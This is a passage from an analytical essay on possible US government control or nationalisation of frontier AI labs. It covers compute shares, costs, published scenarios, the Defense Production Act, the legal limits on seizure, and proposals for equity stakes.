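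These shares are for one lab, and the shares for the whole industry would be smaller. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 28% of the compute of the five largest American labs and about 11% of the AI compute running worldwide. If the government took 75% of the compute of a lab that size, it would have 21% of the five labs' compute and about 8% of the world's AI compute.

Directing a lab's work would also be expensive for the government. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Paying for 20–75% of that would cost $10 billion to $38 billion a year, not including any compensation for revenue from customers the lab could no longer serve.

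### Published scenarios

The best-known prediction of a government takeover is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). In his account, a few hundred leading researchers move to a secure site and the government helps to build an enormous computing cluster. He argues that a start-up can't protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that a private chief executive shouldn't control it.

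Aschenbrenner's project would fall in the table's third row, but it need not involve nationalisation. He thinks labs could work for the Pentagon much as Lockheed Martin does, or form a joint venture with the government and cloud companies. A few hundred researchers would be a small part of a lab's staff but could use most of its compute, so the staff share would greatly understate the government's role. Clearances might delay the move by months unless officials waived the usual checks.

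*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is a fictional month-by-month scenario about a leading American lab called OpenBrain. The Pentagon first hires the company for cyber work, data analysis and research, but Pentagon purchasing rules slow the process. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected the Pentagon to use an other transaction agreement through CDAO and to give the company's orders for data-centre parts a priority rating. Two months after the scenario was published, the Pentagon signed such an agreement with OpenAI, but there is no known priority rating for chips.

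Later in the story, advisers raise the possibility of nationalising OpenBrain. Technology executives persuade the president that this would ruin the company's work, so he instead adds security requirements to its Pentagon contract. In one of the two endings, he uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

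That is a much bigger use of the Act than the priority claims in the table, and it would probably depend on the little-used allocation power. In 2025, the five largest American labs together used 38% of running AI compute, so even a complete merger would have fallen short of 50%. The government would also have had to take capacity from other cloud customers. The labs' share may have grown since.

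### Buying, directing and owning

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government is more likely to gain control of labs step by step, through contracts, rules and security requirements, than to take them over outright. The events of 2026 mostly support this view. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but the Pentagon bought from the company's competitors instead. This was easier because several labs had similar models. If one lab were far ahead, the Pentagon would have no good substitute and more reason to force that lab to cooperate.

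The Second World War also shows that a government can control much of what companies do without owning them. Federal agencies bought most of what the armed forces needed from private manufacturers, but Tassava writes that the agencies closely directed production and heavily influenced how whole industries operated.

A president who wanted to nationalise a lab would probably need a new law. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress had not authorised it. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The Constitution would also require fair compensation. At five times annualised revenue, for example, Anthropic would cost about $340 billion.

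Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that private owners shouldn't control. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), his follow-up, opposes a public rescue of the owners and proposes in its subtitle to "Give them $20 and bus fare". Confiscation would avoid the cost of compensation but would almost certainly fail in court without a constitutional amendment. Ackerman also objects to AI companies becoming part of the security state, so the takeover he wants might reduce their military work.

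In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both public ownership and central management of AI. He points out that people have called for sweeping political control in every major technological revolution, often in the name of safety or security. That pattern is a reason for caution about such calls, but AI may still be more dangerous than earlier technologies.

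Partial ownership has more political support. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic stayed out of that plan, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalisation, a more drastic step, among its political risks.

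A government stake in an AI company would not by itself change the national-security share. The US government took about 10% of Intel in 2025, and Intel kept selling most of its chips to computer makers and data centres. If the Treasury owned 10% of OpenAI, it would receive its share of any dividends and might influence the board, but the military would still need to buy or claim the computing it used.
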